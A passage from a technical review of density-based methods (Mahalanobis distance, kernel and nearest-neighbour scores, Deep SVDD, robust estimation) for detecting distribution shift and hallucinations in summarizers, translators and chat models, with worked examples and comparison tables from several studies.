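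A sensible kernel width is much harder to choose for hidden states than for one-dimensional data, where one can plot the points. Suppose each hidden state has 4,096 independent Gaussian components with variance 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is a sum of 4,096 terms that average 2 each, so its mean is 8,192. For a typical vector, the squared distances to the reference vectors have a standard deviation of only about 157. Among 10,000 reference vectors, the nearest is about 87 away, the average one 90.5 and the farthest 94. Even a foreign vector displaced by eight standard deviations in one direction has an average distance of just 90.9.

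Scott's rule, a standard formula for the bandwidth, multiplies the standard deviation by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, which here gives

$$h = 10{,}000^{-1/4100} \approx 0.998$$

At that width, the nearest reference vector contributes more than $10^{130}$ times as much as an average one, so the score depends on a single neighbour. More data hardly helps, because halving the bandwidth under this rule would take $2^{4100}$ times as many vectors. At $h = 90$, the nearest and farthest vectors contribute almost equally, and the score amounts to the Euclidean distance from the mean. The kernel estimate differs from both extremes only for $h$ between roughly 5 and 20, and finding that range requires tuning.

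Few studies have fitted kernel densities to the hidden states of text generators. The precedent is *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2022), which placed kernels around a classifier's internal vectors. A related method for generated text, Minkowski-KDE, avoids the problem of dimension by estimating the density of distances between texts, which are single numbers. *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025) used it as a baseline on three chat models and four sets of answers. The method's AUROC for hallucination ranged from 38% to 59% and was below chance in four of the twelve tests. Minkowski-KDE takes its vectors from BERT rather than from the generator, so these results are weak evidence about kernel densities on a generator's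 own states. Those states may well be easier to model than the example above because, as Oblovatny and colleagues note, hidden states tend to concentrate near surfaces of much lower dimension, where distances vary more.

### Robust density estimation

In 2022, Yoo and colleagues introduced robust density estimation, the reduced-dimension score mentioned earlier, to detect adversarial inputs to text classifiers. The method has three steps.

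1. Kernel principal component analysis reduces the number of dimensions. It computes a similarity, such as the Gaussian bump above, between every pair of reference vectors and finds the main directions of variation in the centred similarity matrix. The new coordinates of a vector are weighted sums of its similarities to the reference vectors, so they can follow curved structure. With the dot product as the similarity, this is ordinary principal component analysis.
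2. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. In practice, an algorithm starts from a random subset, fits a mean and covariance, replaces the subset with the vectors closest to that fit, and repeats until the determinant stops falling.
3. The score is the MD in the reduced space, computed with the mean and covariance of the chosen subset.

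The second step depends on the first because, in the full space, any subset with no more vectors than dimensions has a covariance determinant of zero, so all such subsets would tie.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the benefit of the second step. Suppose the reference values are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60. Their mean is 20 and their variance is about 400, so a new value of 30 has an MD of 0.25 and passes as normal. The most compact subset of four values omits the 60 and has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.5, so the new value's MD rises to 800. A reference set of scraped news articles could contain such outliers, for example pages with only a copyright notice.

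Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, tested robust estimation on a translator, a summarizer and a question-answering model, using ordinary rather than kernel principal component analysis. The shifted inputs included texts with shuffled words, texts from other datasets and, for translation and question answering, texts in another language. Robust estimation often did well, and on some translation tests it gave useful scores where most ensembles did worse than chance. But plain MD was generally better. When the summarizer's familiar texts were the BBC articles of the XSum dataset, robust estimation on encoder states did poorly while MD gave the best results. On shuffled questions and questions from another English dataset, MD did best, followed distantly by robust estimation. Robust estimation may do worse because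 principal component analysis discards the low-variance directions, but the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the robust covariance.

### The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A nearest-neighbour score avoids a fixed bandwidth by measuring how far one must go from $z$ to reach $k$ reference vectors. If $r_k(z)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest one and $V_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the corresponding density estimate is

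$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(z)^d}, \qquad -\log\hat p(z) = d\log r_k(z) + \text{constant}$$

The distance alone therefore ranks texts in the same order as the estimated density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proposed this score for image classifiers. The method first divides each vector by its length, so it compares only their directions.

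A nearest-neighbour detector needs no covariance matrix, but it must store every reference vector. For the PEGASUS summarizer, whose hidden states have 1,024 numbers, 100,000 vectors take about 410 megabytes, while a covariance matrix takes about 4. Unlike Mahalanobis distance (MD), the nearest-neighbour score also doesn't rescale directions by their variance. This matters less with enough data in few dimensions, because the neighbours then reflect the shape of the distribution. In a thousand dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the directions of greatest variance dominate the distance.

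Two studies ran the score on PEGASUS summarizers trained on XSum and got very different results. Ren and colleagues normalized the vectors and used the $k$ of 1,000 that Sun and colleagues had recommended, without tuning it for text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) used the score as a baseline for a method that learns how to combine token vectors. The other datasets in the table are Newsroom (articles from 38 news publishers), Reddit TIFU (personal stories) and SAMSum (chat dialogues). All figures are AUROCs for detecting distribution shift.

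| Scored text | Shifted dataset | Neighbour, Ren and colleagues | MD, Ren and colleagues | Neighbour, Hofmann and colleagues | MD, Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | CNN/Daily Mail | 88.7% | 65.1% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| Input | Newsroom | 74.3% | 79.9% | 73.8% | 86.4% |
| Input | Reddit TIFU | 94.4% | 97.4% | 94.5% | 98.6% |
| Input | SAMSum | 95.5% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
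| Output | CNN/Daily Mail | 86.0% | 94.4% | 74.2% | 62.7% |
| Output | Newsroom | 79.1% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| Output | Reddit TIFU | 94.8% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 97.1% |
| Output | SAMSum | 96.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.0% |

For inputs, the neighbour scores agree within four points on three datasets but differ by 34 on CNN/Daily Mail. MD hardly changes there, so a general difference between the two summarizers is probably not the cause. One known difference is the number of reference texts. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to 10,000 XSum examples, while Hofmann and colleagues extracted 100,000, so the same $k$ covers a tenth of the smaller set but only a hundredth of the larger one. A different $k$ or unnormalized vectors could also change the result, but either would have to leave the scores on the other three datasets almost unchanged. The 88.7% is therefore weak evidence that neighbours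 detect this shift better than a Gaussian does.

The output results also diverge, but here MD changes even more than the neighbour score. Ren and colleagues fitted the output Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues took their output vectors from the decoder's own generations. This difference may explain part of the 32-point drop in MD on CNN/Daily Mail, and it would affect any score there that uses the same reference vectors.

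### Deep SVDD

Deep support vector data description, or Deep SVDD, trains a small network to pack the reference vectors into a tight ball. The generator itself stays unchanged. If $\psi$ is the small network and $c$ a fixed centre, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\psi(z_i)-c\rVert^2$$

plus a penalty on large weights, and the score of a new text is $\lVert\psi(z)-c\rVert^2$. The hope is that unfamiliar vectors land outside the ball, because the network has learned to compress only the variation among normal texts.

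MD is close to a special case of Deep SVDD. It is the squared distance from the centre after a linear map has rescaled every direction to a variance of 1, and Deep SVDD replaces that map with a learned nonlinear one. Training can collapse, because a network that sends every input to the centre $c$ achieves a perfect loss but detects nothing. The original design therefore fixes $c$ before training and omits bias terms, which would let the network produce the same output for every input.

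Hofmann and colleagues applied Deep SVDD to averaged token vectors. On summarizer inputs, it improved on MD's AUROC, from 69.0% to 75.8% for CNN/Daily Mail and from 86.4% to 91.4% for Newsroom. The other two datasets left little room for improvement. On CNN/Daily Mail, FPR95, here the share of foreign articles accepted as familiar, fell from 92.2% to 74.2%, which is a clear gain but still a high error rate.

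Deep SVDD's gain over MD was less consistent on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model trained on a broad text collection called the Pile. Deep SVDD did better on 4chan posts, scoring 55.6% against MD's 35.3%, which is well below chance, and on company reports. It did worse on tweets, with 81.1% against 97.9%, and slightly worse on medical texts.

An extension called Deep SAD can also train on examples of foreign text. It pulls familiar vectors towards the centre and pushes foreign ones away. With 10,000 web texts as the foreign examples, its average AUROC on summarizer inputs was 99.7%, the same as logistic regression. Its score no longer measures density alone, because the labelled foreign examples also help set the boundary.

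### Two measures of geometry

Two other detectors use distances between hidden states without estimating how probable a text is. The first compares an answer with its own prompt. Oblovatny and colleagues treat the token vectors of the prompt and of the response as two clouds and compute the maximum mean discrepancy between them. For prompt vectors $x_i$ and response vectors $y_j$, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x_i,x_{i'})} + \overline{k(y_j,y_{j'})} - 2\,\overline{k(x_i,y_j)}$$

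where $k$ is a similarity and the bars denote averages over pairs of different tokens. Take the negative distance as the similarity and suppose the prompt vectors are 0 and 2 on a line. Response vectors of 5 and 7 give −2 − 2 + 10 = 6, while 1 and 3 give −2 − 2 + 3 = −1. The estimate can be negative for clouds that overlap.

Hallucinated answers lay closer to the prompt than correct ones, so the detector flags small distances. The proposed explanation is that a correct answer requires the model to transform the source material, whereas a hallucination may only rephrase it superficially. The main support for this conjecture is that false answers repeat the source's wording about as much as correct ones.

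The vectors come from individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, rather than from whole layers. The researchers rank the heads on labelled answers and keep at most six. In the trained version, a small recurrent network compresses the vectors so that distances grow for correct answers and shrink for hallucinated ones. Across three models and four answer sets, the AUROC ranged from 60.0% to 97.9% without this training and from 65.7% to 98.8% with it. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the AUROC for Llama 2 7B was 88.6% with selected heads and 61.4% with selected layers. Even the untrained version needs labels to choose its heads, whereas a density score needs no examples of hallucinations, so the results of the two methods are not directly comparable.

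The second measure, local intrinsic dimension, counts roughly how many directions the data spread in around a vector. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, associate untruthful answers with a higher dimension. The basic estimate uses the same neighbour distances as above:

$$\hat m(z) = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k(z)}{r_j(z)}\right)^{-1}$$

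Local dimension is estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius. Doubling the radius captures twice as many points along a line, four times as many in a plane and eight times as many in three dimensions. Neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 4.7. Distances of 10, 20 and 40 also give about 1, because the estimate depends only on the ratios between distances. A density score would rate a vector with neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 as far more unusual than one with neighbours at 1, 2 and 4, so a text can lie in a low-density region and still have a low local dimension.

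### When flexibility has beaten a single Gaussian

The comparison by Hofmann and colleagues covers the most settings. The table gives its AUROCs averaged over the shifted datasets. For RMD, the researchers used 10,000 background texts for summarization and 100,000 for translation.

| Setting | MD | Nearest neighbour | Deep SVDD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, input | 88.4% | 80.4% | 91.6% | 93.3% |
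| Summarization, output | 86.0% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 97.5% |
| Translation, input | 71.0% | 71.0% | 69.7% | 79.2% |
| Translation, output | 71.5% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Pythia-160M, input | 67.8% | 65.3% | 69.3% | Not tested |

Deep SVDD beat a single Gaussian on the summarizer's inputs and outputs and, narrowly, on Pythia. The nearest-neighbour score beat it on the outputs of the summarizer and the translator. Neither method beat the Gaussian everywhere, and none of these average AUROC gains exceeds 3.2 points. On Pythia, Deep SVDD had a higher AUROC than the Gaussian but a worse FPR95 (89.9% against 76.1%), so it would not help an operator who needs to accept 95% of normal texts.

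Adding a background Gaussian raised the average by 5 to 12 points in the four settings tested. But on translator inputs from legal texts, the AUROC fell from 60.5% with MD to 30.1% with RMD. An operator without suitable background texts might therefore try Deep SVDD on summarizer inputs or a nearest-neighbour score on outputs, but would need held-out shifted texts to tell whether either improved on MD.

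## Scoring the input or the output of encoder-decoder models

In an encoder-decoder model, one can fit a density to the encoder's hidden states, which represent the source text, or to the decoder's, which represent the output. Studies differ on which set is better for detecting distribution shift.

### What each score can detect

An encoder score is available before the model generates any output, so a system can use it to refuse a request or pass the request to another model. But the score depends only on the source text, so if a summarizer samples one good and one useless summary of the same article, both get the same score.

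An operator can also trace an encoder score back to parts of the source. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from an article and recomputed the score. In a scraped news article that contained tweets with emojis, removing the tweets made the article look more normal, while removing sentences from the main text made it look less normal.

A decoder score can't be computed until the model generates output, but it reflects what the model wrote. If a summarizer responds to an ordinary-looking article with "All images are copyrighted", only the decoder score could flag it. The decoder score can also reflect unusual inputs, because cross-attention carries information from the source into the decoder's states.

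A density score on the decoder's states can miss unusual inputs when the output looks ordinary. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) asked the question-answering model T5 for the capital of Romania, and it answered "Bucharest". When they shuffled the words of the question, it answered with a garbled spelling of Chișinău, the capital of Moldova. The Mahalanobis distance of the encoder's states, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.62. The decoder's states would probably change less, because the wrong answer still resembles the name of a city.

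### Detecting shifted articles

Ren and colleagues compared both kinds of score on a summarizer and a translator. The summarizer was PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles, typically with one-sentence summaries. They took the background documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, and also used them to train the logistic regression described earlier.

The shifted articles came from five datasets. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom contain news and count as near shifts, while Reddit TIFU, ForumSum (forum discussions) and SAMSum count as far shifts. To check this grouping, the researchers measured how many word sequences each dataset shared with the XSum training articles. On a combined measure for sequences of one to four words, similarity was 7.3% for held-out XSum articles, 6.2% and 5.3% for the two news datasets, and between 1.2% and 2.8% for the others.

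The table gives the AUROC for telling each dataset from held-out XSum articles. "Classifier" means the logistic regression.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Input RMD | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Input classifier | 99.7% | 95.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
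| Dropout ensemble | 49.7% | 77.4% | 97.6% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Output MD | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% |
| Output RMD | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Output classifier | 98.9% | 98.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Almost every score detects stories and chats, so the news datasets are more useful for comparing the scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity does worse than chance, while input RMD reaches 82.8% and output RMD 95.8%.

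The dropout ensemble also uses the model's own probabilities, but it takes more compute. It generates ten outputs, each with random parts of the network switched off, and averages their perplexities. Even with ten times the compute for generation, it performed at chance on CNN/Daily Mail. Using ten runs instead of five added at most 1.2 points, so more runs would probably not have helped.

Ren and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar articles with a language model that checks whether the article entails the summary. Its AUROC ranged from 44.0% to 74.3%. The model could still be a good check on faithfulness, because a summarizer can write faithful summaries of unfamiliar articles.

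### Detecting shifted sentences

Ren and colleagues trained the translator, a smaller transformer, on the English-French sentence pairs of WMT15, a translation competition. They took the background pairs from the web collection ParaCrawl and the shifted sentences from three other WMT news sets, five specialist collections and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments.

| Shifted sentences | Perplexity | Input MD | Output MD | Input RMD | Output RMD | Input classifier | Output classifier |
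|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News test 2014 | 57.0% | 53.4% | 60.9% | 79.8% | 78.6% | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| News discussions, development set | 49.6% | 67.1% | 73.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| News discussions, test set | 49.4% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 86.3% | 86.1% | 90.4% | 86.5% |
| Law | 39.2% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 38.9% | 35.5% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| Medicine | 36.3% | 70.4% | 78.4% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
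| Koran | 65.7% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 96.3% | 94.2% |
| IT | 34.3% | 82.8% | 90.0% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| Subtitles | 35.9% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| Reddit comments | 63.3% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 94.3% | 92.2% | 96.3% | 93.1% |

RMD has an AUROC between 78.6% and 96.9% on all the datasets except the legal texts, which share much of their vocabulary with the training data. Perplexity's AUROC never exceeds 66% and is well below chance on medical, IT and subtitle sentences. COMET and Prism, two models that estimate translation quality without a human reference, have AUROCs between 43.5% and 72.4%.

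The background term improves detection more here than it did for the summarizer's outputs. It raises the input AUROC from 66.8% to 94.3% on Reddit comments and from 73.7% to 95.7% on the Koran.

### Why the better side differed by task

Ren and colleagues conclude that output scores work better for summarization and input scores for translation. They conjecture that when a summarizer fails, it may repeat itself or write something irrelevant, and that this text is so different from a human-written summary that it strongly affects the output score. They did not test this, for example by checking whether the advantage disappears once the failed summaries are removed.

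The results only partly support the conclusion. For summarization, RMD does better with outputs than with inputs on the two news datasets, by 13.0 and 3.2 points. On the other three datasets, input and output RMD are within half a point of each other. The classifier does slightly better with inputs on CNN/Daily Mail.

For translation, RMD works better on inputs than on outputs on eight of nine datasets, but by no more than 2.1 points outside the legal texts. Plain MD works better on outputs on eight of nine, by 3.5 to 12.6 points. Because the background term reverses the order, we can learn little about translation itself from which side works better.

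Text length could also matter. In the datasets Vazhentsev and colleagues describe, an XSum article averages about 455 tokens and its summary 26, whereas an English sentence and its German translation average about 25 each. Averaging the hidden states of 455 tokens can dilute an unusual passage, and a one-sentence summary may concentrate whatever the model drew from that passage. A sentence and its translation are nearly the same in content and length, so their scores should be similar, as they are for RMD. No experiment has separated this explanation from the one about failed summaries.

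### Near and far shifts under the classifier

The classifier has the highest AUROC on most datasets, and its lead is largest on CNN/Daily Mail inputs, at 99.7% against 82.8% for RMD. It is trained on labelled examples of XSum and web text, so it can give most weight to the features that separate the two. Because XSum comes from a single publisher, the BBC, those features might include its house style. RMD is not trained on these labels and adds up differences in all directions.

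But AUROC compares each shifted dataset with XSum separately, so a score that gave CNN articles and chat dialogues the same high value would reach 100% on both without distinguishing a mild shift from a severe one. Ren and colleagues plotted the scores and found that the classifier came close to this, with largely overlapping scores for near and far datasets. Under RMD, the two news datasets lay between XSum and the far datasets.

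The linear form of the classifier offers a likely reason. Suppose reference vectors have mean (0, 0) and variance 1 along both axes, while background vectors have mean (4, 0), variance 1 along the first axis and variance 9 along the second. Both collections are symmetric around zero on the second axis, so logistic regression ignores it. A news article at (4, 1) and a chat at (4, 6) then get identical scores. Their RMDs are very different:

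$$\mathrm{RMD}(4,1) = 17 - \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 16.9, \qquad \mathrm{RMD}(4,6) = 52 - 4 = 48$$

An operator who is willing to summarize articles from other news publishers but not chats can set a cut-off between these near and far shifts with RMD, but not reliably with the classifier. RMD also correlated better with human ratings of the summaries when the researchers pooled the datasets.

### Shuffled words, new domains and other languages

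Vazhentsev and colleagues tested MD without a background term on a wider range of models and shifts. They fine-tuned the multilingual model mBART to translate English into German (WMT17) and into Russian (WMT20). They also trained BART summarizers on four datasets: XSum, emails with their subject lines, movie reviews with the critics' consensus, and debate arguments with their topics. For question answering, they used a small T5 model without further training on their two question sets.

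The main competing methods were ensembles. For translation and summarization, the researchers trained five copies of each model with different random seeds and combined their predictions. They computed 14 ensemble scores, some measuring the total uncertainty of the combined prediction and others measuring disagreement among the five models. The table shows the best of the 14 for each translation test. Choosing the best score after the fact favors the ensembles, because an operator would have to pick one in advance. "Likelihood" is the model's length-normalized probability, averaged over its candidate translations.

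| Translator | Shifted inputs | Encoder MD | Decoder MD | Likelihood | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | Shuffled words | 100% | 86% | 58% | 77% |
| English-German | French | 92% | 67% | 37% | 86% |
| English-German | Audiobook transcripts | 100% | 94% | 80% | 97% |
| English-German | Reddit comments | 75% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| English-Russian | Shuffled words | 95% | 77% | 88% | 88% |
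| English-Russian | French | 74% | 47% | 87% | 88% |
| English-Russian | Audiobook transcripts | 86% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| English-Russian | Reddit comments | 72% | 60% | 79% | 81% |

Encoder MD performed best in every test on the German translator. French inputs show why likelihood failed in these tests. The model sometimes copied a French sentence word for word with high confidence. In one such case, the most probable candidate's likelihood gave an uncertainty of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while encoder MD gave 0.97.

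The detector may have scored perfectly on audiobook transcripts by responding to capitalization rather than to spoken or literary language, since the printed examples are entirely in capital letters.

On the Russian translator, encoder MD performed worse than plain likelihood in three of four tests. According to the main text, MD performed slightly worse on French and Reddit inputs but beat every ensemble on the transcripts with both translators. The appendix contradicts this for Russian, where encoder MD scored 86% and the best ensemble scored 97%. The appendix gives the same 86% in a separate experiment. Robust density estimation on the encoder, another density score, did best on that test, at 100%.

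The study does not explain why likelihood worked so much better with Russian. Perhaps a translator trained to write Cyrillic is less likely to copy French text, and so does not become confident in a wrong output. That would explain why likelihood's AUROC on French inputs rose from 37% to 87%, but not why encoder MD's fell from 92% to 74%.

Density scores did best on summarization. Over 16 pairings of familiar and shifted texts, encoder MD ranged from 87% to 100%. The gap between methods was largest for the summarizer trained on movie reviews. On shifted inputs from emails, debates and XSum articles, likelihood scored 22%, 34% and 23%, and the best ensemble scored 68%, 56% and 64%. A dropout method that compares several generated summaries with each other reached at most 78%. Encoder and decoder MD both scored 100% on all three. The summarizer had only 2,685 training reviews from which to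 estimate the covariance of BART's 768-dimensional hidden states, so a large shift can be detected even when that estimate is rough.

There were exceptions here too. When the XSum summarizer received movie reviews, encoder MD scored 87%, the best ensemble 91% and decoder MD 95%. With shuffled emails, decoder MD scored 79%, likelihood 93% and encoder MD 100%. Subject lines average about seven tokens, which may be too few to show the effect of shuffling.

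In question answering, encoder MD detected Russian versions of English questions perfectly and had an AUROC of 95% or 96% on shuffled ones. Questions from the Mintaka dataset were harder to tell apart from one of the two familiar sets, with an AUROC of 87%. Decoder MD ranged from 65% to 86%, and the best ensemble beat it on shuffled questions. Some ensemble scores had an AUROC of only 2% on Russian questions because they rated nearly every one as more certain than the English questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the model produces frequent tokens when it cannot process the input. In one example, it answered a Russian question with meaningless word fragments.

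The ensembles were also slow. In the German test with shuffled words, generating translations took 834 seconds with one model and 9,533 seconds with the ensembles. Extracting hidden states for the density scores added about 150 seconds to ordinary generation, and computing MD took 2 seconds or less. Saving the states during generation could avoid most of the extraction time.

### Does the encoder's lead depend on pooling?

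Across all three tasks, encoder MD beat decoder MD in 23 of 30 tests, tied in five and lost in two. Averaging the last layer might suit encoders better than decoders, so Vazhentsev and colleagues tried other ways to obtain one vector per text. They replaced the average over tokens with the maximum of each coordinate, and the last layer with the average of all layers. The table gives the mean AUROC over the seven tests in their appendix, four on translation and three on question answering.

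| Tokens | Layers | Encoder MD | Decoder MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Last | 88% | 74% |
| Maximum | Last | 79% | 67% |
| Average | All | 85% | 69% |
| Maximum | All | 66% | 54% |

The encoder leads in every row, and averaging the last layer works best for both the encoder and the decoder, but results vary between individual tests. For the Russian translator, using the maximum raised decoder MD from 77% to 83% on audiobook transcripts but lowered it from 60% to 38% on Reddit comments. Combining the maximum with all layers reduced encoder MD on the transcripts to 13%. These pooling methods are all simple, and a learned one, such as the attention pooling of Hofmann and colleagues, could change the comparison.

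The encoder's lead conflicts with the results of Ren and colleagues, where plain MD did better on outputs than on inputs in 11 of 14 tests. The two studies used different models and different shifts, and no dataset in the BART tests is as close to XSum as CNN/Daily Mail is. The studies may also have fitted their decoder Gaussians to different kinds of text.

### Human-written or generated reference outputs

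The reference set for the decoder can consist of human-written outputs, as in the study by Ren and colleagues, or model-generated ones. The decoder processes a human-written summary token by token, as in training, and the detector records the hidden states. At test time the model generates the summaries, so output MD with a human-written reference set compares machine-written with human-written text even when the article is familiar. An operator should set the cut-off on generated summaries of normal articles, because human-written ones may have systematically different scores.

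The choice of reference outputs might explain why output MD did so much worse on CNN/Daily Mail when Hofmann and colleagues repeated the XSum experiment. The other scores in this table stayed within four points:

| Score on CNN/Daily Mail | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 41.7% |
| Input MD | 65.1% | 69.0% |
| Input RMD | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| Input classifier | 99.7% | 99.5% |
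| Output MD | 94.4% | 62.7% |
| Output RMD | 95.8% | 93.4% |
| Output classifier | 98.9% | 98.5% |

A large difference between the summarizers or the test articles would probably have affected more than one row. The larger reference set in the later study is also an unlikely cause, because more data should improve the covariance estimate, and input MD did rise slightly.

In their formulas, Hofmann and colleagues compute the output vectors by running the decoder on the encoder's states, and they fit the new method to the same vectors. This suggests that they fitted MD to generated summaries too, but they never say so.

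Such a change could lower the AUROC a lot. Suppose generated summaries of foreign and familiar articles differ by three standard deviations in one direction and not at all in 500 others. Suppose also that human-written summaries have the same standard deviation as generated ones in the informative direction but twice the standard deviation in the other 500. MD divides by the reference variance, so a Gaussian fitted to human-written summaries gives the uninformative directions a quarter of the weight that one fitted to generated summaries does. The AUROC is then about 0.76 with the human-written reference and 0.58 with the generated one. If human-written summaries varied more in the informative direction instead, the generated reference would do better, so one cannot predict from theory alone whether the change would raise or lower the AUROC.

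Two observations fit this explanation. First, the background term raises the output AUROC by 31 points in the later study, compared with 1.4 in the original. One would expect this difference if uninformative variation, common to generated summaries of news and of web pages, had dominated the later MD. Second, Vazhentsev and colleagues, who define their decoder vector as an average over generated tokens, also found decoder MD weak.

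Other results fit this explanation less well. Output MD fell by only 6 points on Newsroom and by less than 2 on Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, so the explanation would have to apply mainly to CNN/Daily Mail. Perplexity on Newsroom also fell, from 66.5% to 52.9%, so the two teams may have used different generation settings or test samples. The translation experiments can't be used to test the explanation because the two studies' translation models behave too differently. On IT sentences, perplexity had an AUROC of 34.3% in the original study and 91.3% in the later one.

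The published results therefore do not establish the cause. A direct test would fit one Gaussian to human-written summaries and another to generated summaries of the same XSum articles, then use both to score the same outputs. Without such a test, the 94.4% for output MD is less reliable than the result for output RMD on CNN/Daily Mail, which is above 93% in both studies.

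## Choosing the reference and background texts

The reference set determines what counts as normal for a density score. For a model tuned on one dataset, the natural choice is the training set or a sample of it. Ren and colleagues trained their summarizer on BBC articles and their translator on WMT15 sentence pairs, so a high score means that a text is unlike the training data. RMD still requires choosing a background set, and for a chat model the reference set is hard to choose too.

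### Two background sets for one translator

Ren and colleagues wanted a background that was as general as possible and used the same unit of text as the model's inputs. Their translation model processes single sentences, so they used sentences from ParaCrawl rather than whole web pages from C4. To see how much this choice mattered, they split the C4 pages into sentences and refitted the background Gaussians. The table gives the AUROC of RMD with each background.

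| Shifted sentences | Input, ParaCrawl | Input, C4 | Output, ParaCrawl | Output, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News test 2014 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| News discussions, development set | 86.6% | 91.6% | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| News discussions, test set | 86.3% | 91.1% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Law | 38.9% | 26.9% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| Medicine | 84.0% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Koran | 95.7% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
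| IT | 95.9% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Subtitles | 96.9% | 98.5% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Reddit comments | 94.3% | 95.3% | 92.2% | 94.7% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of background and that both backgrounds rank the datasets in the same order. The average input AUROCs, 84.3% and 84.0%, support the first claim, but the results for individual datasets changed much more. With C4, the input AUROC rose by 5 points on the news discussions and fell by 12 on the legal texts. On IT sentences it fell by 3.5 points, which nearly doubles the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 4.1% to 7.6%. The order by AUROC also changed, with IT dropping from the second most detectable dataset to the fourth and medicine falling below the 2014 news test. The logistic regression was even more sensitive, and its output AUROC on legal texts fell from 50.7% to 29.4%.

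The distance to the WMT15 Gaussian is the same in both versions, so all these changes come from the subtracted background distance. Suppose a legal sentence has an MD of 560 to the reference, and its distance to the background is 500 with ParaCrawl and 600 with C4. Its RMD is then 60 with ParaCrawl and −40 with C4. Legal sentences may be more common in ParaCrawl, which consists of text that websites publish in two languages, but Ren and colleagues did not check this.

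The background should therefore contain the kinds of text the detector is supposed to flag. A background of mostly normal text is no use either. If it matched the reference set exactly, the two distances would cancel and every text would have an RMD of 0.

### Why a chat model has no obvious reference set

Vazhentsev and colleagues, in their 2025 study of decoder-only models, give two reasons why a chat model's pretraining data does not work as its reference set, though it would be the counterpart to the translator's. First, the data is extremely large and usually unpublished. Second, even if it were available, the model would perform unevenly on it and could do badly on some tasks.

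The second reason would apply even if every developer published its data. A translation model's training set consists of examples of the task done well, so resemblance to it is at least weak evidence of a good output. Pretraining data also contains rumours, fiction and popular errors. A question about a common misconception can closely resemble many pretraining texts, and the model may answer it wrongly because of them. The data is also so varied that a single Gaussian fitted to it would be very broad, so few inputs would look unusual.

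Researchers have therefore turned from the model's training data to examples of the task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for instance, fits MD, RMD and robust density estimation to the model's answers to questions from each task's training split, which the model may never have trained on. A high score then means that an answer is unlike the model's other answers on this task, some of which are wrong.

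### Fitting the Gaussian to correct answers only

Vazhentsev and colleagues removed the wrong answers from the reference set. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. Each model answered the training questions, and an automatic check compared its answers with the reference answers. The researchers fitted the Gaussian only to the tokens of answers that passed.

| Task | Datasets | Training questions | Condition for entering the reference set |
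|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | XSum, SAMSum, CNN/Daily Mail | 2,000 each | AlignScore above 0.3 |
| Medical questions | PubMedQA, MedQUAD | 2,000 each | AlignScore above 0.3 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 408 | AlignScore above 0.3 |
| School mathematics | GSM8k | 2,000 | Exact match |
| Short answers | CoQA, SciQ, TriviaQA | 5,000 each | Exact match |
| Multiple-choice exams | MMLU | 5,000 | Exact match |

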